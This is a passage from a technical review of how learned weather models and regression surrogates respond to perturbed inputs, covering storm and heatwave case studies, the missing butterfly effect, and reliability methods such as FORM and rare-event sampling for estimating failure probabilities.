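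The maps looked very similar. In both, the storm's strength depended mainly on a filament of moist air about 40 km wide, stretching from west of the Azores towards Portugal. The learned model's map had generally lower peaks and coarser patterns. It also showed a sensitivity high in the atmosphere. Baño-Medina and colleagues know of no physical explanation for this sensitivity and suspect it is spurious. They call the comparison "purely qualitative", because the two models used different starting data, variables and grids.

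They also ran SFNO with perturbations that followed the slopes and were about as large as real initial errors. After 36 hours, the kinetic energy had changed by 15 to 50 m²/s², in a storm where it exceeded 200 m²/s². Reversing the sign of the perturbation roughly reversed the effect, so the slopes predicted the effect well at this range. SFNO's error over the bay was 58 m²/s², and a plausible initial error in an unlucky direction could account for much of it.

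One storm is weak evidence, but Doyle and Lloveras (2026) report correlations of 0.7 or more between learned and physical sensitivities in over 100 cases (*Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, workshop slides). At a correlation of 0.7, one sensitivity map accounts for about half the variance in the other (0.7² = 0.49). The two maps would often show the same general area to observe, but could still differ on a particular flight track.

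Perkan (2025) checked a learned model's slopes without using an adjoint. On average, the slopes indicated that the tropics had a negligible influence on forecast errors in the middle latitudes. Separate experiments that held the tropics close to the real weather during the forecast also suggested this.

### Storm Pedro: five days ahead

Doyle and Lloveras applied the method to Storm Pedro, which brought floods to France and gusts of 36 m/s to Spain in February 2026. They used GraphCast, a learned model from Google DeepMind that predicts the global weather six hours ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input. Its five-day forecast misplaced pressure patterns over western Europe and the eastern Atlantic, with errors of about 80 to 100 metres in the height of the 500-hPa surface, a standard measure of the flow about 5.5 km up. Doyle and Lloveras searched for the change to the starting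 conditions that would most reduce the errors in this region.

The largest changes lay far upstream, near a ridge of high pressure, and grew quickly as they travelled along the jet stream. Doyle and Lloveras then split the perturbation into western and eastern parts and ran each separately to trace the sources of error. The western part grew faster and had more effect on the jet stream and the moist air heading for Europe.

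Splitting a finished perturbation by region doesn't give the strongest perturbation for either region. An engineer choosing between western and eastern flights would need to run two masked searches, one for each region, with equal budgets.

The search also required data on the weather five days later, so nobody could have used it on 13 February to plan flights. Planning needs a target that the model itself predicts, such as the kinetic energy in the Xynthia study. CW3E (2025), the research centre at the University of California San Diego that led that study, expects such maps to guide flights in its Atmospheric River Reconnaissance campaign. More than 20 research flights took place around the time of Storm Pedro. Doyle and Lloveras list the use of learned sensitivities in those campaigns as future work, so it is not yet known whether flights chosen this way improve forecasts.

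They consider GraphCast's slopes valid to ten days or more. No adjoint can check them at that range, so other evidence is needed.

### The 2021 heatwave: a small change that repairs a forecast

In late June 2021, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest reached 49.6 °C, breaking the Canadian record by 4.6 degrees. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) cites a study in which no long-range physical model predicted the heatwave's magnitude when started ten days before temperatures began to peak.

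Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, asked whether a better initial condition would have been enough to forecast the heatwave accurately. They ran GraphCast, computed the gradient of the forecast error with respect to the initial condition by working back through every six-hour step, and adjusted the initial condition to reduce the error. Repeating this many times cut the ten-day error by more than 90% over the Pacific Northwest and by 85% globally. The adjusted initial condition gave a similar improvement in Pangu-Weather, a learned model with a different design. Vonich and Hakim took this as a sign that the adjustment corrected the estimate of the atmosphere and not a quirk of GraphCast.

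*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) tests this on a much larger sample, with two forecasts for every day of 2020. The squared error at ten days fell by at least 77% in each of the 732 forecasts and by 86% on average, which corresponds to a drop of about 63% in the typical error. The search did not explicitly limit the size of the changes, but the average change was about as large as the errors that initial conditions normally contain.

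This time the second model, Pangu-Weather, benefited much less. Four days into the forecast, the new initial conditions had lowered the squared error by 62% in GraphCast and by 21% in Pangu-Weather, where some forecasts became worse. The difference is partly because GraphCast starts from two states six hours apart and Pangu-Weather from only one, so Pangu-Weather did not use half of the adjusted data.

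Vonich and Hakim give several reasons to doubt that their search is an adversarial attack. One is that an attack maximises the error, while their search minimises it. That reason is weak, because the targeted attacks of Arce and colleagues also minimised a distance, and this search can be read as a targeted attack with the true weather as its target. The search could change about 10.8 million numbers, which gives it many ways to exploit the model.

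A better argument is that the average change makes physical sense. It strengthens the tropical circulation, which weather-balloon data suggest is too weak in ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather that supplied the initial conditions. But adding this average change to every initial condition reduced the error by only 1% to 2%. Almost all the improvement came from changes specific to each forecast, which have no such independent support.

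### Correcting the atmosphere or the model

An error in the forecast can come from the initial condition or from the model, and a change to either can cancel it. Suppose the forecast error is $b$, a change $e$ to the initial condition moves the forecast by $Je$, and a change $w$ to the model's weights moves it by $Kw$. Any pair with $Je+Kw=-b$ removes the error, so we cannot tell from the corrected forecast whether the initial condition or the model was wrong.

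Miyawaki, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *On the robustness of AI model forecast skill and initial condition uncertainty*, found signs of this in the heatwave. When they ran eight learned models from the initial conditions of the 2024 study and of another group, accuracy varied widely. In 1,000 runs of NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations with learned components, many different initial conditions led to an accurate long-range forecast. They suggest that the successful initial conditions may cancel model error. This weakens the conclusion that Vonich and Hakim drew from the improvement in Pangu-Weather alone.

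Vonich and Hakim (2026) have since examined the problem themselves in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They kept the initial condition fixed and fitted a small correction to GraphCast's weights for each of 36 forecasts. This reduced the error by 76%, compared with 79% for changing only the initial condition and 80% for changing both.

They then used Pangu-Weather to check each change to the initial condition. The search could make a change only if it improved the forecasts of both models. If only GraphCast's forecast improved, the search changed GraphCast's weights instead. The table gives the reduction in error for the height of the 500-hPa surface over ten days.

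| Change applied | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
|---|---|---|
| Initial condition, no referee | 79% | 14% |
| Initial condition, with referee | 31% | 21% |
| Initial condition and weights, with referee | 75% | not applicable |

Most of the improvement in GraphCast therefore came from changes that did not also improve Pangu-Weather's forecast. The 31% may underestimate how much a better initial condition could help, because the check against Pangu-Weather often stopped the search. The rise from 14% to 21% in Pangu-Weather's improvement is weak evidence that the initial condition became more accurate, since the search accepted only changes that reduced Pangu-Weather's error. A third model, preferably a physical one, would give a fairer test, because GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were both trained on ERA5 and may share its errors.

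Without the matching initial condition, the correction to GraphCast's weights improved forecasts by 7% on the first day but made them 9% worse on the fifth, so it does not fix the model in general either. Vonich and Hakim say the correction may overfit, that is, fit one particular stretch of weather without improving the model.

The same caution applies when a search makes an event worse. *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025) uses the slopes of NeuralGCM to search for a hotter version of the 2021 heatwave, and finds one 3.7 °C beyond the extremes of a 75-member ensemble. Like random noise in the flight study, the ensemble fell far short of the worst case the model could produce. This doesn't establish whether the atmosphere could have produced such a heatwave, and running other models from the same initial condition would be a first check.

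### Too little response to tiny errors

The sensitivity maps concern errors of roughly realistic size, but much smaller errors expose a different fault. In the real atmosphere, small-scale disturbances such as the turbulence in a thundercloud grow within hours and spread to larger scales. Smaller initial errors grow faster at first, so each improvement in the initial condition extends the forecast by less than the one before. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense, and it is why most meteorologists expect detailed forecasts to be limited to about two weeks.

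In 2023, Selz and Craig tested Pangu-Weather by running it from almost identical initial conditions. According to Vonich and Hakim, the forecasts moved apart with a doubling time of about one day, but without the rapid early growth expected from the butterfly effect. If errors of every size double once a day, each tenfold reduction in the initial error extends the forecast by 3.3 days (log₂ 10), so repeated reductions would extend it without limit. With a butterfly effect, each reduction would add less time than the one before. If the first added 3 days, the next 1.5, the next 0.75 and so on (invented figures), the total would never exceed 6 days.

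Pangu-Weather, like the flat model in the earlier example, would pass a test of the fooling error at a tiny budget even though it responds too weakly. Using it to estimate the value of better instruments would give too high an estimate, and an ensemble started from very small errors would show far too little uncertainty.

Later models still have the problem. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up by Selz and Craig that found it in learned models of very different designs, including generative ones, which produce many possible forecasts instead of one. In the 2026 paper's own tests, two physical models amplified the smallest disturbances by orders of magnitude within a day or two, but none of the learned models did.

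They also trained networks to predict past weather from present weather. This should be practically impossible, because small errors grow rapidly when the equations of a physical model are run backwards. Their network nevertheless remained skilful 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. It could only do so by ignoring the small scales where the errors would grow.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the insensitivity to the training data, which leave out small, fast processes. They tested this explanation on a simple set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at long time intervals, made accurate forecasts and showed no butterfly effect. Networks of the same design trained on the full data responded to tiny errors much as the true equations do, but their forecast errors were about seven times larger. All the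 networks were trained with the same error measure, so the measure alone can't explain the difference.

Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions with different time steps, shows a similar pattern. The 24-hour version gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days but had no butterfly effect. The 1-hour version amplified tiny errors quickly, but its forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. This comparison is harder to interpret because the 1-hour version takes 24 steps for each step of the 24-hour version, so its own errors have more opportunities to build up. It also produced more small-scale variation than ERA5 contains, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that its response is the real butterfly effect.

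Ignoring tiny errors seems to help with a single forecast of large-scale weather. Vonich and Hakim suggest that small-scale errors may only weakly affect large scales in the real atmosphere too. If so, the learned models' weak response to these errors would be correct. Their main evidence was that GraphCast had skill beyond 30 days when given adjusted initial conditions, but their 2026 results on overfitting have made them less sure of that interpretation.

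An engineer can look for this fault by perturbing the initial condition at several budgets, each perhaps ten times smaller than the last, and running a physical model from the same perturbed conditions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that learned and physical models respond similarly to large disturbances, so a test at a single budget can miss the fault.

### Altered observations

Insensitivity to tiny errors therefore doesn't protect a model against a larger, well-aimed change. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) presents a deliberate attack on GenCast, a generative model trained on ERA5. The attack alters weather observations to make the model forecast an extreme event that isn't coming. The aim is to reach a chosen level of extremity with as little added noise as possible, so each attack concerns one forecast for one place and time.

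Even a perfect model would make a wrong forecast from false observations, as with a misreported inlet velocity in the heat exchanger study. Running a physical model from the same altered observations would show how much of the false event is due to GenCast and how much any forecasting system would have predicted. If the physical model also forecasts the event, retraining GenCast would not solve the problem, and the forecasting centre would have to detect the false observations before using them.

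## From a worst case to a probability of failure

Someone who falsifies weather observations can choose the change that does the most harm, but sensor noise and rounding errors would produce that change only by chance. An engineer who has found a harmful change therefore still needs to know how likely it is to occur. Since the 1970s, structural engineers have had a method for working out how far loads and material strengths can stray from their expected values before a structure fails, and converting that distance into a probability.

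### The first-order reliability method

In 1974 Hasofer and Lind proposed measuring the distance in standard deviations of the uncertain quantities. For a regression model, these are the errors in the input variables. Suppose the errors $e_i$ are independent and Gaussian (they follow the bell curve) with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, and the tolerance is $t$. The reliability index is

$$\beta=\min_e\ \sqrt{\sum_i\left(\frac{e_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2}\quad\text{subject to}\quad |T(x+e)-T(x)|\ge t.$$

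The error that attains this minimum is the design point. It is also the most probable failure, because the density of Gaussian noise falls with distance from zero. Apart from the units, it is the smallest harmful perturbation sought in the EEG study. Earlier sections mostly measured changes against the spread of a variable across the data, whereas here the unit is the standard deviation of the recording error. If flight distances have a spread of 500 km and recording errors have a standard deviation of 5 km, a 50 km change is 0.1 times the spread but 10 standard deviations of the error.

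The first-order reliability method (FORM) then replaces the failure boundary with a flat one through the design point. Only the component of the noise perpendicular to this boundary affects whether the noise crosses it, and that component is a standard Gaussian variable. The probability of failure is therefore about $\Phi(-\beta)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that such a variable is below $z$. A β of 3 gives 0.13%, and a β of 5 gives 2.9 in 10 million.

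Take a nearly linear model with 49 input variables, a gradient of length 2 and a tolerance of 1 in either direction. Each variable has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The smallest change that causes failure has length 1/2 = 0.5, while the noise typically has length 0.1 × √49 = 0.7. The noise is thus usually longer than a change that would break the tolerance. But it moves the prediction by a standard deviation of only 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so β is 1/0.2 = 5. The prediction can fail upwards or downwards, so the probability is

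$$2\,\Phi(-5)=5.7\times10^{-7},$$

or about 6 in 10 million. The noise spreads its length over 49 directions, and only one of them affects the output.

On a curved model, the estimated probability of failure depends on where the engineer takes the slopes. As *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) explains, an older index by Cornell uses the slopes at the expected values, here the case itself, while FORM uses those at the design point. In the earlier case B, the prediction moves by $2e+20e^2$ when one variable changes by $e$. With a tolerance of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the slope at the case puts failure ten standard deviations away, with a probability of about 10⁻²³. Failure actually begins at $e = 0.179$, so β is 3.6 and the probability is about 1.7 in 10,000.

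The usual way to find the design point is the Hasofer-Lind-Rackwitz-Fiessler iteration. Each step takes the slopes at the current point and moves to the nearest error at which a linear model with those slopes would fail. For case B, the iteration moves to 0.5, then 0.27, 0.19 and 0.18. Two worked examples in *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) took six and seven iterations to reach β values of 2.74 and 3.56.

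The design point also shows which variables matter. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applies FORM to a soil slope whose strength varies from place to place, using surrogates fitted to 500 solutions from a neural network. The variables describing cohesion, which binds the soil together, account for 86% of the squared distance to the design point. In the earlier example with slopes of 3, 4 and 12 and equal noise, the third variable would account for 144/169 = 85%. Removing all the noise from that variable would multiply β by 13/5, which would raise a β of 3 to 7.8 and make failure practically impossible.

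### Same distance, different probabilities

The distance to the nearest failure determines the probability of failure only under FORM's assumptions. In every row of the table below, the nearest harmful change has length 0.5, as in the example with 49 variables.

| Change to the example | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| None | 6 in 10 million |
| The model fails whenever any one variable moves by 0.5 | 3 in 100,000 |
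| In one case in 10,000, a fault makes all the noise ten times larger | 6 in 100,000 |
| Sensor drift shifts the prediction by 0.4 | 0.13% |
| All slopes are equal, and the errors have a correlation of 0.1 | 3.8% |
| The prediction rises by four times the squared length of the error | 99.8% |

The model that fails when any one variable moves too far has 98 separate failure regions, one in each direction for every variable. FORM with a single design point would count only one of them.

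The fault that enlarges the noise gives the errors a heavy tail: extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution. FORM can handle other distributions by converting them to Gaussian ones, but only if the engineer knows the shape of the tail. A thousand calibration readings contain almost no information about an event that happens once in 10,000.

Drift reduces the tolerance left for noise. When it takes up 0.4, only 0.6 remains on one side, and β falls from 5 to 3. Drift also persists from one reading to the next, so averaging repeated readings would reduce the noise but not the drift.

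Correlated errors reinforce one another, whereas independent errors mostly cancel. In that row, where each of the 49 slopes is 2/7, a correlation of only 0.1 between the errors raises the standard deviation of the prediction from 0.20 to 0.48. A shared power supply or a common calibration error could easily cause a correlation of this size. FORM can include the correlation if the engineer measures β with the full covariance matrix of the errors, but testing each sensor on its own will not reveal it.

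The last row is an extreme case of curvature. Failure begins at a distance of 0.5 in every direction, and the noise is almost always longer than that. A flat boundary leaves out nearly all the failure region. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* lists strong curvature near the design point and multiple design points among the conditions that make FORM less accurate. The second-order reliability method (SORM), which *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016) describes, fits a curved surface at the design point instead of a flat one.

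A Lipschitz constant also limits the effect of curvature. If every variable has independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ and the model has a Lipschitz constant $L$, a standard theorem limits the probability that the prediction is more than $t$ above its median to at most $\Phi(-t/(L\sigma))$. The same limit applies to falling more than $t$ below it. With $L=2$, this gives the same 6 in 10 million, however curved the model is and however many failure regions there are. The engineer still has to check by sampling that the median under noise is close to the original prediction. In the last row of the table, the median is 1.9 higher, and no Lipschitz constant exists because the slope keeps growing. A bound as loose as the one for the flight network would make the limit on the probability useless.

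### Worst-case and random responses

The comparison between the smallest harmful change and typical noise also explains why random noise did so little in the earlier experiments. On a linear model with slopes $m$, the worst perturbation of length $\delta$ moves the output by $\delta\|m\|$. A random perturbation of the same length moves it by $\delta\|m\|$ times the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient. The squared cosines with $d$ perpendicular directions add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the typical random response is smaller than the worst case by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. For the mean response, the exact ratio is

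$$\frac{\text{worst case}}{\text{mean random response}}=\frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac d2\right)}\approx\sqrt{\frac{\pi d}{2}},$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The ratio doesn't depend on the slopes. It is 2.4 for 4 variables and 8.7 for 49.

Linear classifiers follow the same pattern. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), a linear classifier with 2,500 variables was at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to worst-case perturbations. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) studies the intermediate case, where a search can use only $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$. The smallest harmful perturbation is then about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as in an unrestricted search, so a search limited to 1% of the directions needs a perturbation only ten times as long.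 The same formula holds for a search limited to a subset of the input variables if all slopes are equal. If a few variables have most of the slope, as in the flight model, the perturbation has to be lengthened much less when the subset includes them.

The 2021 experiments allow a check because Gupta and colleagues scaled their random noise to the same budget as their attacks. Each observed ratio below is the fooling error from the attack divided by the fooling error from one of the three kinds of noise, at the smaller l2 budget.

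| Dataset | Columns | Expected ratio | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant | 4 | 2.4 | 2.9–3.1 |
| Red wine | 11 | 4.1 | 2.4–3.0 |
| Abalone | 10 | 3.9 | 12–18 |
| Flights | 14 | 4.6 | 4.4–4.5 |

The abalone data have ten columns because the one categorical variable, with three categories, becomes three yes/no columns. The flight data match the formula if the network received one column per variable. If the flight categories also became separate columns, the network received 49 columns, and the expected ratio would be 8.7.

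For wine, the low ratio fits the curvature found earlier, since the attack has less effect than the slopes at the case imply. Curvature is a less likely explanation for the high abalone ratio, because that model was close to linear within the budget. Rounding alone doesn't explain the high ratio either, because although the noise errors have only one significant digit, the ratio is still 14 at the doubled budget.

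The noise may have been shorter than the attack. Gupta and colleagues write that they normalised it "to meet the desired bound", but noise below the bound would also meet it. Noise between a fifth and a third of the full length would explain the abalone results, and noise about four fifths of the full length would explain the power plant results. But the flight results fit full-length noise, so the scaling would have to differ between datasets.

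The attack perturbations may instead have been longer than the noise perturbations. If the attack budget used a covariance matrix with correlations and the noise budget did not, the attack could make larger changes in directions where the variables rise and fall together, as a shellfish's length and weight do. But even if all ten columns were perfectly correlated, this would raise the expected ratio only to about 12. The published details leave the question open, but reporting the lengths of both kinds of perturbation would settle it.

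### Estimating rare failures

An engineer who doesn't trust FORM's assumptions can draw noise at random, run the model and count the failures. This works for any model and any noise that a computer can generate, but it is slow. According to *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations*, estimating a probability of about $10^{-k}$ to within 10% takes more than $10^{k+2}$ samples. For the worked example's probability of 6 in 10 million, that means about 175 million runs. A single case would take four days at two milliseconds per run, the speed of the heat exchanger surrogates.

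Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, use multi-level splitting, which divides one rare event into a chain of more common ones. The method requires only a score that is positive when the model fails, so for regression an engineer can use the deviation minus the tolerance.

1. Draw 10,000 noise samples and find the deviation that only the worst tenth exceed, about 0.33.
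2. Keep that tenth and copy its members at random until there are 10,000 samples again.
3. Move each copy many times in small random steps that follow the noise distribution, and reject any step that takes the deviation below 0.33.
4. Find the deviation that the worst tenth now exceed, about 0.52, and repeat until the threshold reaches the tolerance.

The later thresholds would be about 0.66, 0.78, 0.88 and 0.98. Of the samples above 0.98, 57% would exceed the tolerance of 1. The estimate would then be 0.1⁶ × 0.57 = 5.7 × 10⁻⁷.

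Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Exact verification had already shown that 172 of 500 safety properties could fail. Splitting found a failure for each of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Plain sampling took three minutes per property and, with 10 billion samples, missed the eight rarest failures.

They also tracked an image classifier as it was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Failures became rarer for random changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 they began to increase again after about 20 rounds. Testing only changes of up to 0.1 would not have revealed this increase.

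The estimate comes out too low if the random steps don't explore the failure region thoroughly. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, use the model's gradient to guide the steps. They first checked their method on a linear model, for which $\Phi(-\beta)$ is exact, with failure probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹². For one handwritten digit, the probability of failure was about 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. Their method needed ten steps per stage to reach this figure, while the method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500. On a large photograph classifier, the older method returned zero where the probability was about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸, so an estimate of zero does not prove that the model cannot fail.

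Tit and colleagues can guarantee accuracy only as the number of samples approaches infinity. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) tests the simpler claim that the probability of failure is below a critical level, and its guarantees hold for a finite number of samples.

Probabilities this small also hold only for the assumed noise. If a loose cable makes the model fail once in a million readings, it causes ten billion times as many failures as noise with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁶.

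A worst-case search can make sampling faster. In importance sampling, the engineer draws noise around the design point, where failures are common, and weights each sample to correct for this choice. For an upward failure in the worked example, about 570 runs would then give 10% accuracy, compared with 350 million for plain sampling. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to find the starting points and compares the results with FORM and SORM. The method was accurate on two sets of small images, but it depends on the quality of the attacks and cannot handle large photographs. *Statistical Reliability ML*, a software package from Thales, the company behind the flight data, offers plain sampling, FORM and importance sampling, and can also use attacks to find the design point.

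If the attack misses a failure region, few or no samples land there, and the estimated probability of failure is too low. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) calls such underestimation dangerous and extremely hard to detect. Its version of importance sampling needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) reduces the risk of missing a region by using integer programming to find the important failure points one after another, though this becomes slow for large networks.

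### From tested cases to new ones

FORM and these sampling methods estimate the probability that noise breaks one given case. To approve a model, an engineer may also want the probability that a new case can be broken, which is the share of cases for which some perturbation within the budget exceeds the tolerance. The two probabilities can differ greatly. If every flight were like the worked example, a perturbation within a budget of 0.5 could break any of them, but noise would break only about one in 1.7 million.

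The failure rate in use is the first probability averaged over all cases, and a few fragile cases can dominate it. If one flight in a thousand had a β of 2 and the rest had a β of 5, the average would be about 80 times higher than if all had a β of 5. Tit and colleagues note that such cases make the overall rate large enough to estimate by plain sampling, even where the rates for most single cases are far too small.

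Estimating the share of breakable cases requires a random sample. If a share $p$ of all cases can be broken, then $n$ independent random cases all survive with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on the share:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

If the search had broken none of the 310 heat exchanger cases, the upper limit would have been 0.96%. An engineer needs about 3,000 cases without a failure to bring the limit below one in a thousand. When some cases fail, the same reasoning gives a range. With one variable free, the search broke 53 of the 310 cases for S-DeepONet. If these were a random sample, between about 13% and 22% of new cases would break.

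The limit applies only to cases that this search can break. If the search finds only half of the breakable cases, 310 survivors are consistent with a true share of almost 2%. The engineer must also draw the sample from the conditions in which the model will operate, and must not have used those cases to tune the model. The cases must be independent too, which can be the hardest condition to meet. The 739,891 test flights would give a limit of 4 in a million if none failed, but flights on the same day share weather and congestion, so they are equivalent to a smaller number of independent flights.

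The calculation isn't valid for hand-picked cases, because it assumes every breakable case had the same chance of selection. Suppose 5% of flights can be broken, all of them on days with thunderstorms. A random sample of 310 flights would miss them all about once in 8 million attempts, while 310 flights picked from clear days would miss them every time. The calculation would give 0.96% in both situations.

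### Risk bounds from the training data

Setting cases aside for testing is expensive when each one requires a flight or an experiment. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, estimate the share of breakable cases from the training data alone. They use support vector regression, which here fits a band around the predictions, and count a case as broken if any allowed change takes it outside the band. The allowed changes can include changes to the output as well as the inputs.

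Counting only the broken training cases would understate the risk, because training fitted the band to those cases. Campi and colleagues therefore also count the cases that touch the edge of the band, including any perturbed copies used in training. If the total is $k$ out of $N$ training cases, the risk for new cases is near $k/N$. The roots of a polynomial give exact lower and upper limits on this risk, which narrow as $N$ grows. The limits hold at a confidence level the user chooses, for almost any distribution of the data.

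Campi and colleagues tried this on data from NASA flights of a remotely piloted model aircraft, built to 5.5% scale and flown into a stall. The model predicts the lift coefficient, a measure of how much lift the aircraft produces, from two angles that describe how the aircraft meets the air. They trained it on 1,350 points from 12 flights and set four others aside. The limits below hold with 99.99% confidence.

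| Training | Half-width of the band | Risk without changes: limits | Measured | Risk with allowed changes: limits | Estimated from other flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original points only | 0.127 | 0.27–3.17% | 1.36% | 4.8–12.0% | 7.6% |
| With 15 perturbed copies per point | 0.150 | up to 2.93% | 0.20% | 0.20–2.93% | 1.36% |

Widening the band by 18% cut the upper limit on the risk under allowed changes to a quarter. For the band trained on the original points, the count was 108, or 8% of the cases. If 108 of 1,350 fresh test cases had failed, the ordinary calculation would have given limits of roughly 5% to 11% at the same confidence. The limits from the training data were therefore almost as precise as those from a separate test set of equal size.

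The estimates in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. Campi and colleagues obtained them by multiplying the failure rate on the four remaining flights by four, as if each group of four points were perturbed versions of one case. They acknowledge that this overestimates the risk in one way and underestimates it in another, and hope the two errors roughly cancel. The 1,350 points also came from only 12 flights, so a random draw from them supports conclusions about other moments in those flights. Conclusions about a new flight depend on whether the allowed changes cover the differences between flights.

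In a synthetic test with 500 cases, training on perturbed copies lowered the limits from 7.2–22% to 2.5–13% and widened the band by 24%. Campi and colleagues also recommend recalculating the limits for larger and smaller allowed changes to find the size at which the risk exceeds an acceptable level or jumps.

The theorem covers models whose training is a convex optimisation problem, one in which any local minimum is also the global one. This includes support vector regression, even with curved bands, but not neural networks such as the flight-time model. Engineers therefore still need to test neural networks on random cases not used in training.
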